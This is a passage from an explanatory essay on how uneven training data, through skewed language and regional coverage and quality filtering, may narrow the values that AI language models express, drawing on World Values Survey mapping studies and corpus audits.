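# How uneven training data can narrow the values of AI models

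## What value centralisation means and how training data could cause it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. Models that handle pictures, speech or video learn from corpora of those media. People wrote or recorded most of this material, and some groups contributed far more of it than others. One possible result is value centralisation, in which a model's answers to questions about values fall in a narrower range than the answers of the people it serves, usually close to those of one group. The phrase is uncommon. *The World Wide recipe* (2024), a paper on collecting data with local communities, warns of "increased centralisation of values" in very large models, but most researchers write of Western bias, cultural bias or homogenisation.

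Training starts with pretraining, which uses by far the most data. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Repeating this over a very large corpus produces a model that predicts text well. The procedure rewards the model only for matching the corpus, regardless of whether the views in it are right or widely held in the world.

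Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. In preference optimisation, they push it towards answers that people or other models ranked higher. The training data changes a good deal from stage to stage. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined public datasets from each stage. These ranged from a cleaned multilingual web crawl for pretraining to a late-stage reasoning dataset in which nearly nine items in ten are mathematics.

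A model can pick up values from text that states no opinion. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) describes how values pass from people to training data, then to models and the text they write. One of its examples is the Australian expression "tall poppies", which refers to people who have risen too far above everyone else and whom others would like to cut down. The attitude to success that the expression carries is harder to translate than the words.

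### How a corpus comes to be uneven

The imbalance that gets the most attention is between regions and languages. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from data that was 93% English, according to figures collected by Johnson and colleagues. French came second at 1.8%. English accounted for about 45% of the web in 2021 but was the first language of only about 5% of people, so it was heavily overrepresented on the web and even more so in GPT-3's training data. Unequal internet access explains part of this. About 29% of people in Africa were online at the time, against 97% in northern Europe, so even a corpus holding the entire internet in every language would have left out large parts of humanity. Many newer corpora cover more languages, but the underlying shortage of text in languages other than English is still severe. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and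 Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages as digitally disadvantaged, meaning that mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers do not support them. Language is also only a rough guide to region, since people in many countries with quite different values write in English, Spanish or Russian.

Training data is also uneven across modalities, such as text, speech and video. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets and recorded where the organisations that made them are based. North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), and over 60% of the hours of speech and video. African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2% in every modality. The audited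 text is post-training data, not the much larger web crawls used for pretraining, and an organisation's location may differ from that of the people in its dataset, as when a laboratory in California compiles recordings of Swahili. Even so, the audit suggests that a model trained on several modalities gets a different regional mix from each, and that adding video to text does not by itself make up for the shortage of African and South American data. The relative representation of languages and countries had not significantly improved in a decade, though the absolute number of each rose every year.

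Quality filtering can also widen an existing imbalance in the data. Developers seldom train on raw web pages. They first run a quality filter, either a hand-written rule or a trained classifier, to decide which documents or images stay in the corpus. These filters are often described as selecting for information density, the amount of usable knowledge a document holds for its length, but in practice that means whatever the filter scores highly. Some groups' pages may score higher than others'. English supplies nearly half of all web addresses and, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a disproportionate share of the high-quality text behind leading models. Suppose a group writes 30% of the pages on the web, and a filter keeps a quarter of its pages but half of everyone else's. The group's share of the corpus drops to about 18%.

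### Values and cultural knowledge

A model may know a lot about a culture without expressing the values common in it. For example, it might list every dish served at a Bengali wedding but, when a user asks whether a daughter should marry against her parents' wishes, answer much as a student in Amsterdam would. Many studies of "culture" in language models measure only cultural knowledge, so their results are little evidence for or against value centralisation.

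*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by how each treats culture. Some treat it as knowledge that a model can recall or recognise, such as foods, holidays and customs. Others treat it as preference, meaning the moral, social and political attitudes that a group shares, which researchers usually get from surveys. A few look at how people perform culture in conversation and in particular situations, and others test for stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks fall under knowledge or preference. Facts and general cultural references also made up the largest part of the culturally marked material in every training dataset that Sahu and colleagues tagged. They think this helps explain why models do better on trivia-like tests of culture than on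 tests of unstated preferences.

Value centralisation is a claim about preference, so the evidence for it has to come from tests of preference. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise these tests, because averaging a country's survey answers assumes that the country is a single culture whose people agree, when much of what anthropologists study is their disagreement. That criticism seems right, and it is a reason to look at the spread of answers within a country as well as the average.

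### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

Most attempts to measure a model's values are based on the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world the same questions since 1981, in waves several years apart. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and included 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to draw a cultural map, a chart that shows each country as a point.

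The map has two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress the individual's freedom to plan a life apart from family obligations. Sweden and its neighbours are towards the upper right. Countries tend to move in that direction as they grow richer and better educated.

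It is based on only ten questions. In eight of them, respondents say how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how justifiable homosexuality is, how justifiable abortion is, and how proud they are of their nationality. In the other two, they choose the most important national goals from a list (order, more say for the people, stable prices and free speech) and choose from another list the qualities that children should learn at home.

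Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map and then placed five of OpenAI's models on it. They started from 393,536 sets of human answers, taken from the World Values Survey and its European sister study, and put every question on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted sums of the ten answers that best capture how respondents differ. After a rotation that makes the axes easier to interpret, and a rescaling, a respondent's position is

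x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01,

where PC1 and PC2 are the respondent's two weighted sums. A country's point is the average over its respondents. The two axes together capture 39% of the variation among individuals, so most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is not on the map at all. They do much better with country averages, where Inglehart and Welzel put the figure above 70%.

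Tao and colleagues placed each model on the map as if it were another respondent. They told it that it was "an average human being", asked it the ten questions, and converted its answers into a position using the weights they had derived from people. They did this with ten versions of the instruction ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) and averaged the results to reduce the effect of wording, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could finish. None of the versions names a country, so the result reflects the model's default answers. They measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point. GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

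Nguyen and Ahmad's later study, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), tested a wider set of twelve models, including several built in China, and found much the same general direction. The ten that answered enough questions to be placed on the map all fell in its self-expression half, although changing the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units.

### What "narrow" can mean

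GPT-4o's position near Finland is an example of a shifted average, meaning that the model's typical answer differs from that of its users. The shift is large for Jordanian users and very small for Finnish users.

A model can match a population's average view and still lose the spread of views within it. If a country is split down the middle over some question and a model always gives the neutral answer, the model's average is right, but it represents almost nobody. A single point on the cultural map cannot show this because it marks only the average of the answers, not how much they vary.

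*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the variation in models' replies with the variation in people's preferences, as any claim about lost variation must. In the study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favourite among several replies to everyday chatbot requests. Some of the replies leaned towards one end of a cultural-map axis. The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies to the same requests and used another model to score where those replies fell on the map. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English replies lay almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores. This gap is large, though the comparison is not perfectly even because people chose between existing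 replies while the models wrote their own.

A shift in a model's values and a loss of spread often occur together. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported that prompting ChatGPT in English reduced the variance of its answers and moved them towards American culture.

Narrowing can also mean that different models converge, so that a user who dislikes one model's outlook gains little by switching to another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, and suggests overlapping pretraining data as a possible cause but does not test this. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies often write strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time,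 they reported only two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with newer models and found the river in 80.5% of replies, with the rest spread across many other images. Their more serious objection is that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people might often choose the river too.

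Models that use similar metaphors don't necessarily hold similar values, and the evidence on whether their values converge is mixed. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. This is hard to reconcile with full convergence, even though the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the same half of the map as the American ones. Two models can both lean towards self-expression and still rank particular values differently.

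### From an uneven corpus to a default answer

A small calculation shows how an imbalance in the data could produce a shifted average. Suppose two groups write everything in a corpus. Group A writes 80% of the text, and 75% of what it writes about some policy is favourable. Group B writes the other 20%, and 25% of that is favourable. A perfect predictor, one that reproduces the frequencies of the corpus exactly, has no cue about who is speaking. It favours the policy with probability

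0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

If the two groups are equally numerous in the world, 50% of people favour the policy, and the default is 15 points too high. If group B makes up 80% of the population, true support is 35%, and the default is 30 points too high. In both cases the predictor reflects the corpus accurately, and the error arises because the corpus is a poor sample of the population.

If the prompt makes it certain which group the speaker belongs to, the prediction becomes 75% for A and 25% for B. Both are correct, and the 80/20 split no longer affects them. The split still affects the prediction when the prompt gives only a weaker clue. For example, a phrase that B's writers use nine times as often as A's raises the probability that the speaker is from B from 20% to about 69%. The prediction is then about 40%, still well above B's real 25%.

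Real language models do something like this, at least in simple settings. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author: believers in one set of propositions, believers in a different set, and people who accepted both sets, contradictions included. The articles were not labelled by author. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas fixed that state to the average for one type, 89% of what the network wrote matched that type's beliefs. He concluded that such a model represents several types of author and selects among them based on context, rather than holding a single belief of its own about a disputed proposition.

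Imbalance in a corpus should therefore mainly affect the default answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cultural knowledge. When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange, as in America. When the user asks about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers green. Evidently the language was too weak a cue, but naming the country was enough. Tao and colleagues ran a similar test for values by telling the models which country an imaginary respondent came from. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, and its average distance over all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. However, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A perfect predictor would not imitate Finns less accurately after being told their nationality, so the calculation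 leaves something out.

Among other things, it leaves out scarcity, which is easy to confuse with imbalance. Suppose the corpus contains 800 documents by A on the policy and 200 by B. With 200 documents, the random error in the estimate of B's support is about 3 percentage points. If A writes ten times as much, the default rises from 65% to 74%, but the estimate for B is just as accurate because B still has 200 documents. If B has only 10 documents, the random error is about 14 points, and no cue can make the answer reliable. A language with plenty of text but a small share of the web may suffer mainly from imbalance. A low-resource language, which has little digital text however many people speak it, also suffers from scarcity, and the model may not have learned its speakers' values reliably enough for a cue to bring them out.

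The calculation also doesn't explain why the range of views would narrow. A predictor that gives a 65% chance of an answer in favour still gives a 35% chance of one against, so a user who asked many times would get both views in roughly those proportions. The minority view would disappear only if something turned the 65% majority into a near-certain answer, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

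There are four competing views on where the narrowing comes from. The first is that it comes from uneven coverage of regions and languages, the second that it comes from filtering data for quality, and the third that it comes from fine-tuning after pretraining. The fourth is that no mix of data can settle whose values a model should express. These views differ on whether the values that researchers measure in models are really there, whether changing the data changes the model, and whether curated data can correct a language model's values.

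## The view that uneven coverage of regions and languages sets a model's values

On this view, a model's values depend mainly on who wrote its training data. English speakers and people in rich countries wrote most of it, and the model learned to predict what they would write, so its answers to questions about values resemble theirs. The imbalance is very well documented, and there is good evidence that models reproduce it in simple matters, such as which countries they mention. The evidence that it shapes their values is mostly correlational, so other explanations are possible.

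### The size of the imbalance

The 93% English share of GPT-3's training data is dated, but people still quote it because there are few newer figures. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, point out that the developers of later proprietary models have withheld comparable figures. Researchers therefore study open corpora, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A filtered version supplied 60% of GPT-3's training data, according to Johnson and colleagues.

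English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' shares of Common Crawl pages with their shares of speakers worldwide. English had 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, Chinese had 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic had 0.7% and 4.1%. Relative to its number of speakers, English had about 13 times as many pages as Arabic.

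Many other languages have very small shares. The table combines the July figures with those in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, and *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1.35% | Mortazavi and colleagues |
| Czech | 1.15% | *M-GATE* |
| Korean | 0.84% | *M-GATE* |
| Persian | 0.70% | Mortazavi and colleagues |
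| Arabic | 0.65% | Mortazavi and colleagues |
| Hindi | 0.2% | *Chitrakshara* |
| Malayalam | 0.017% | *Chitrakshara* |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | *M-GATE* |
| Khmer | 0.009% | *M-GATE* |

The number of speakers explains little of this order. Czech has more pages than Arabic, and Tagalog, with roughly 80 million speakers, has about as many as Khmer. Wealth seems to matter more. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the languages of wealthy countries appear widely on the web, while those of low- and middle-income countries have too little text even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. People's choice of language matters too. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's tiny share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet, and a Filipino blogger's posts in English count as English text.

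Coverage is also uneven among languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, lists the contents of FineWeb-2, a large open corpus of non-English web text. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents, Mandarin for 12.7%, German for 9.4% and Spanish for 8.9%. Arabic accounts for 1.3%, so German has more than seven times as many documents. Developers of multilingual models may also keep English in the majority. In the training mix for *MrBERT* (2026), English supplies 4.12 trillion of 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%, and every other human language listed is European.

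A language can have a small share of the training data and still have plenty of text. Persian has only 0.7% of the pages, but Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, which is enough for learning how Persian speakers write, so its problem is mostly imbalance rather than scarcity. They argue that Persian does lack labelled data for many tasks, including the records of people's preferences that developers use in post-training. Javanese text is scarce, at least in the multilingual corpus mC4, which has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The Javanese text would fill only a few novels.

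Regional shares are harder to measure than language shares. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by the country code in their web address. In 2026, Europe had 29.7% of pages, Asia 8.9%, South America 3.0% and Africa 0.6%. Another 45% had addresses ending in .com or .net, which could come from anywhere, so the true regional shares are unknown. Africa's and Asia's shares have grown since 2016, when they were 0.24% and 2.5%. Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented and, in December 2024, started a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this. English text is also regionally skewed. C4, the English counterpart of mC4, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

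Some sources dispute that these figures describe the web. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for only 20% of web pages and Chinese for 19%. *M-GATE* also warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. If they are right, Chinese speakers write a far larger share of the web than of the crawl. This wouldn't weaken the coverage view, because models learn from the crawl, not the whole web, but it would shift some of the blame for uneven coverage from the people who write web pages to the people who collect them.

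### How English associations could reach other languages

Imbalanced training data alone could move a model's default answers towards those of English speakers. But a prompt in Tagalog is a strong clue that the speaker is not American. If the model still answers much as an American would, something must carry the English pattern over to other languages. The proposed explanation is that the model uses the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, across languages.

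A multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for every language. Training searches for parameters θ that make the total prediction error as small as possible:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + w₃L₃(θ) + …

Here L₁ is the average error on text in one language, w₁ is that language's share of the training text, and so on for the other languages. In the *MrBERT* mix, the weight on English is 0.67 and the weight on Finnish is 0.0027, about 250 times smaller. Training will therefore favour an adjustment that lowers the error on English even if it raises the error on Finnish by 200 times as much. The two languages need not conflict, and a large model has room to treat them differently where they do. Where it doesn't treat them differently, training favours whatever lowers the error on English.

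Developers want languages to share parameters because a model that has learned from English text what a hospital is does not have to learn it again from Finnish text. This cross-lingual transfer lets models work in languages for which they have seen little data. Attitudes could transfer in the same way. If English text usually treats moving out of one's parents' home as a mark of success, the model may attach that judgement to the general idea of moving out, and so to the Tagalog words for it.

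A simple formula shows when this would matter. Suppose the model starts from the English pattern, gives it as much weight as K documents, and then corrects it with n documents in the local language:

estimate = (n × local support + K × English support) / (n + K).

If 25% of local writers and 75% of English writers favour some policy, and K is 1,000, the model's estimate of local support is about 67% with 200 local documents and about 27%, close to the true figure, with 20,000. Real models do not compute this formula, but it captures the prediction that transfer should distort values most in low-resource languages and much less in languages like Persian. It also suggests why naming a country in the prompt might not be enough, since the prompt would specify whom to imitate without correcting the model's estimate of their views.

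The support for this last step is fairly thin. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that multilingual models seem to work better "in English" internally and that stereotypes from languages with a lot of data appear in languages with little. The orange pumpkin that GPT-4o gave a Japanese-speaking user is a similar case. But these are facts and stereotypes, and values might not transfer in the same way. Prompting ChatGPT in English moved its answers towards American culture, so language clearly makes some difference to values, and any transfer is incomplete.

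### The evidence on values

The best-known evidence is the cultural-map study by Tao and colleagues. Its results are now dated, but all five OpenAI models it tested gave default answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and the later study of twelve models had broadly similar results. Tao and colleagues suggested that the likely reason was the dominance of English in the training data. They could not check this because OpenAI has not released the training data for its newer models.

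In an older experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 texts from several countries, some of which expressed values at odds with majority opinion in the United States, and noted where the values changed in its output. In some cases, the values shifted towards dominant American ones. The study was exploratory and used a small set of texts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

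If uneven coverage sets a model's values, the model should best fit the countries that supply the most text. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), came closest to testing this across many countries. They put 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and told it to answer as an average person without saying where that person lived. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the spread of real answers in each of 64 countries and territories. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the amount of probability that must move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by how far it must move along the answer scale. A smaller distance means a better fit. They repeated the test with a country named in the prompt.

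They then asked which of the five parts of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) predicted a good fit. Only national income per head and being Western did after they accounted for the other parts, with standardised coefficients of −0.47 and −0.32. These are hard to compare because income is a continuous scale and being Western is a yes-or-no label, but the statistical evidence was also stronger for income (p = 0.004) than for being Western (p = 0.047). Rich East Asian countries and Russia also fitted relatively well. Since the model represented the poor worst, "Western bias" may be a slightly misleading name for the problem.

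Wealth fits the coverage view well, as richer countries put more text online. To test the link, Qi and colleagues needed to know how much each country had contributed to the training data. They could not find out, so they used three stand-ins:

- **Internet population**, the number of internet users in the country, had no correlation with fit.
- **Internet percentage**, the share of the population online, did not explain the effect of wealth or of being Western.
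- **Internet freedom**, a Freedom House rating of access, censorship and users' rights, explained part of both effects.

The coefficients imply that only about a quarter of the association between wealth and fit ran through internet freedom.

This is weaker evidence than it may first appear. The simplest version of the coverage view predicts that countries with more people online should fit better, and they didn't. A defender could answer that the number of users is a poor guide to the amount of text in the corpus, since China has the most internet users of any country but Chinese has under 6% of Common Crawl pages. Internet freedom is also an odd proxy for the amount of text, and may instead reflect whether people can write what they think. Russian and Chinese are the two largest languages where people may not be able to write freely, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts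 state media at only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. If censorship shapes the data in those languages, it probably does so mostly through what everyone else leaves out. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the East Asian and Russian group was well represented without especially high internet freedom.

Comparing models from different countries looks like a more direct test. Fenech-Borg and colleagues wrote 200 prompts about dilemmas and social situations, such as whether an employee should work on their own promising project or help the team meet a deadline. Half concerned individualism and half concerned power distance, or how far people accept that power is shared unequally. GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and −1.05 on power distance, while the Chinese model ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. Each model's scores were close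 to those of its home country, and the researchers concluded that models are "statistical mirrors" of their training data.

These numbers deserve little weight. The researchers gave each model each prompt only once, although the models' answers vary between attempts, and they identify the Chinese model only by example, as ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. The contrast between autonomy and harmony that Kan and colleagues reported agrees with these numbers, but the cultural map, which put Chinese and American models in the same half, does not. Both results fit the coverage view if Chinese developers train on a lot of English web text as well as Chinese, but then almost any outcome would fit it until someone publishes the share of each language in the training data.

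### The objection from post-training, and the reply

All of this evidence is correlational. Countries with a lot of text online are also rich, well educated and home to most of the companies that build models. GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot were trained on different corpora, but their developers also wrote different guidelines, hired different people to rank answers and answered to different governments. Any of these differences could make one model more individualistic than the other. Kan and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to both pretraining and later human feedback. Qi and colleagues also name human feedback as a possible source, and add that internet freedom might partly measure where the people giving that feedback live.

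The best way to check whether fine-tuning explains all of the skew is to examine models before any post-training. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) tested ten pretrained models, all now old, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and OpenLLaMA families. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries coming next. Because the models had learned from English text, they compared these probabilities with the number of English speakers in each country. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

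They counted a country as erased if its real share of speakers was more than three times the probability the model gave it. The overall score adds up the shortfalls:

erasure = sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ) over the erased countries,

where pᵢ is country i's real share and qᵢ is the model's probability. A country with 8% of the speakers and a probability of 2% adds 0.08 × log 4, or about 0.11. Bigger populations count for more, and so do worse shortfalls. Averaged over 955 wordings of the prompt, 22 countries fell below the line for at least one model. Five of them did so for all ten: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda.

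This study is the strongest evidence for the coverage view because it also compared the model with its training data. Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-NeoX. Measured against real populations, the model and the corpus both had an erasure score of 0.46. Against the corpus's counts, the model scored only 0.08, so it had reproduced the corpus's skew almost exactly. Model size made little difference, so a larger model trained on the same text would probably have done the same.

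The researchers say they have not established the cause by experiment, since they never changed the corpus, but a match this close is hard to explain any other way. A more serious limitation is that naming a country is not the same as holding a value. Later training can also undo much of the skew that pretraining produces. When the researchers briefly fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to match the real populations, adjusting only a small part of its parameters, most of the erasure disappeared, and the model became only about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text.

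In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well two families of pretrained models, OPT and BLOOM, predicted English tweets from different parts of the world. They collected tweets from the areas around 927 airports in some 130 countries and built more than 86,000 samples. To keep the topics similar, each sample had one tweet for each of the same 250 common words. Both families did best on tweets from North America and the UK and worst on those from South and Southeast Asia.

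OPT was trained only on English and BLOOM on 46 languages, yet the places whose English tweets were easy to predict were much the same for both model families, with correlations mostly in the upper 0.80s. Adding languages to a corpus thus seems to do little to improve predictions of English written by Indians or Nigerians. It may not be enough to fix a model's values either, because the missing people may also be missing from the English text. The models predicted English tweets from Argentina and Spain better than Australian ones, so the pattern doesn't simply follow how much English each country writes. Neither wealth nor geography fully explained the differences.

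In the survey by Oyemike and colleagues of 385 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where training data coverage is poor, 51.9% reported cultural or linguistic problems. These included misread accents and dialects, and answers that assumed Western norms. The survey cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, and it had no comparison group in a well-covered country.

These results answer the objection for country names and for language. For values, the answer is still an inference. A model that predicts Nigerian English badly and rarely mentions Nigeria has probably also learned less about what Nigerians value. This seems likely to be a partial explanation, but it does not show how much of the gap between GPT-4o's values and Jordan's existed before OpenAI began fine-tuning.

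The imbalance may also start to reinforce itself. Schwöbel and colleagues warned in 2023 that models' output would return to the internet and become training data for later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages in Common Crawl, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. If that text reflects the models' default values, the values in English data could become narrower than those of the people who write in English, even if no developer changes the mix of languages. A direct test of the coverage view would train the same model twice, changing only the regional mix of the data, and give both versions the same post-training and survey. Experiments with image datasets and with models built for one region come closer to this test than any comparison of finished chatbots.

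## The view that filtering for quality narrows the values in the data

The figures for Common Crawl describe what a crawler collected, but developers discard much of that text before training. If the pages they keep come disproportionately from people who write in a certain way or about certain things, the corpus may hold a narrower range of values than the web did, even within one language. There is good evidence that filters remove some groups' writing more often than others', though the measured regional differences are fairly small. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether training on a filtered corpus narrows a model's values, so that part of the argument is an inference.

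### How a quality filter works

The best-documented example is the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus that many later projects have copied. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers made it from FineWeb, a set of 15 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, read 460,000 pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as the page met successive criteria. The prompt told it to concentrate on school-level knowledge, so that it would not simply favour highly technical pages.
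2. Scoring the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to predict the scores, using 410,000 of the pages as examples.
3. The small model scored every page in FineWeb, and the developers dropped those that scored below 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The filter worked well by the developers' own standard. The developers trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, one on each corpus, and filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. They also chose the threshold of 3 by comparing scores on tests like these, and they never checked whose pages remained after filtering.

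Developers working in other languages have adopted the same scale. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a filter for German text trained on a Llama model's scores for 500,000 pages, and *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes one for Arabic trained on scores for 100,000 pages from the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B. Some developers tighten the filter as training goes on. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), later training phases used only the top 50% of pages by educational score, and then only the top 35%.

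An older design skips the scoring by a large model. Developers collect a reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score of a page x under an ideal classifier as

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and on the web. A kind of page that is three times as common in the reference set as on the web scores 0.75, and one that is three times as common on the web scores 0.25. A page can therefore score badly just because the people who built the reference set rarely included anything like it.

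Neither design measures information density directly. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) come closest to defining it in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They hypothesise that quality is "a measurable density of information and logical coherence", which would make it the same in every language. In support, they found that models trained on French text did about as well on tests when the text was selected by a classifier trained only on Nordic languages as when it was selected by one trained on French. But they could not tell whether the classifier had learned to recognise dense information or only the formatting their reference texts share across languages, such as Wikipedia's layout.

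### How a small gap in scores becomes a large one in the corpus

Suppose people in two regions write in the same language, with 80% of the pages coming from region A and 20% from region B. Quality scores in both regions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 1.5 in A and 1.2 in B. It would be hard to tell most pages from the two regions apart by score. The table shows what remains after filtering at different thresholds.

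| Threshold | Pages kept from A | Pages kept from B | Ratio | B's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 21.2% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 1.9 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.4 | 9% |

A strict threshold keeps only the far end of each curve, where a small shift in the average makes a large proportional difference to the number of pages kept. The same gap of 0.3 points therefore has a much larger effect when a developer keeps a few per cent of the pages than when it keeps a third.

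Filtering changes a model's default answer less than the table may suggest. In the earlier example, where 75% of A's pages and 25% of B's favour a policy, a threshold of 3 would raise the default from 65% to 69%. Filtering does more damage by making B's text scarce. Of B's 200 documents on the policy, about 7 would survive, and the random error in the estimate of B's views would grow from 3 percentage points to 16. A loss like that would matter much less in a very large corpus.

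The example also assumes that the B pages that pass the filter are typical of B. This may be the most doubtful assumption, since people who write like a textbook probably differ from their neighbours in education, income and age, and so in their values. A filter could therefore narrow the range of views within a region without changing that region's share of the data.

### Whose pages filters remove

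The largest study of this question, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), covers filters that are now old. The researchers collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their owner. From these pages they extracted the owner's occupation, main topic and country, and they got the country right about 91% of the time. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six were quality filters, including reconstructions of those used for GPT-3 and for Gopher, an early Google DeepMind model. The other four were language identifiers, which developers use to decide whether a page is in English.

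Quality filters often gave pages from Asia low scores. The Gopher rules, which check features such as length, repetition and common English words, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, the highest share for any region, and 26% from Northern Europe, the lowest. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages it removed had Chinese paragraphs beside the English ones, and others had foreign names and places that led it to misidentify the language.

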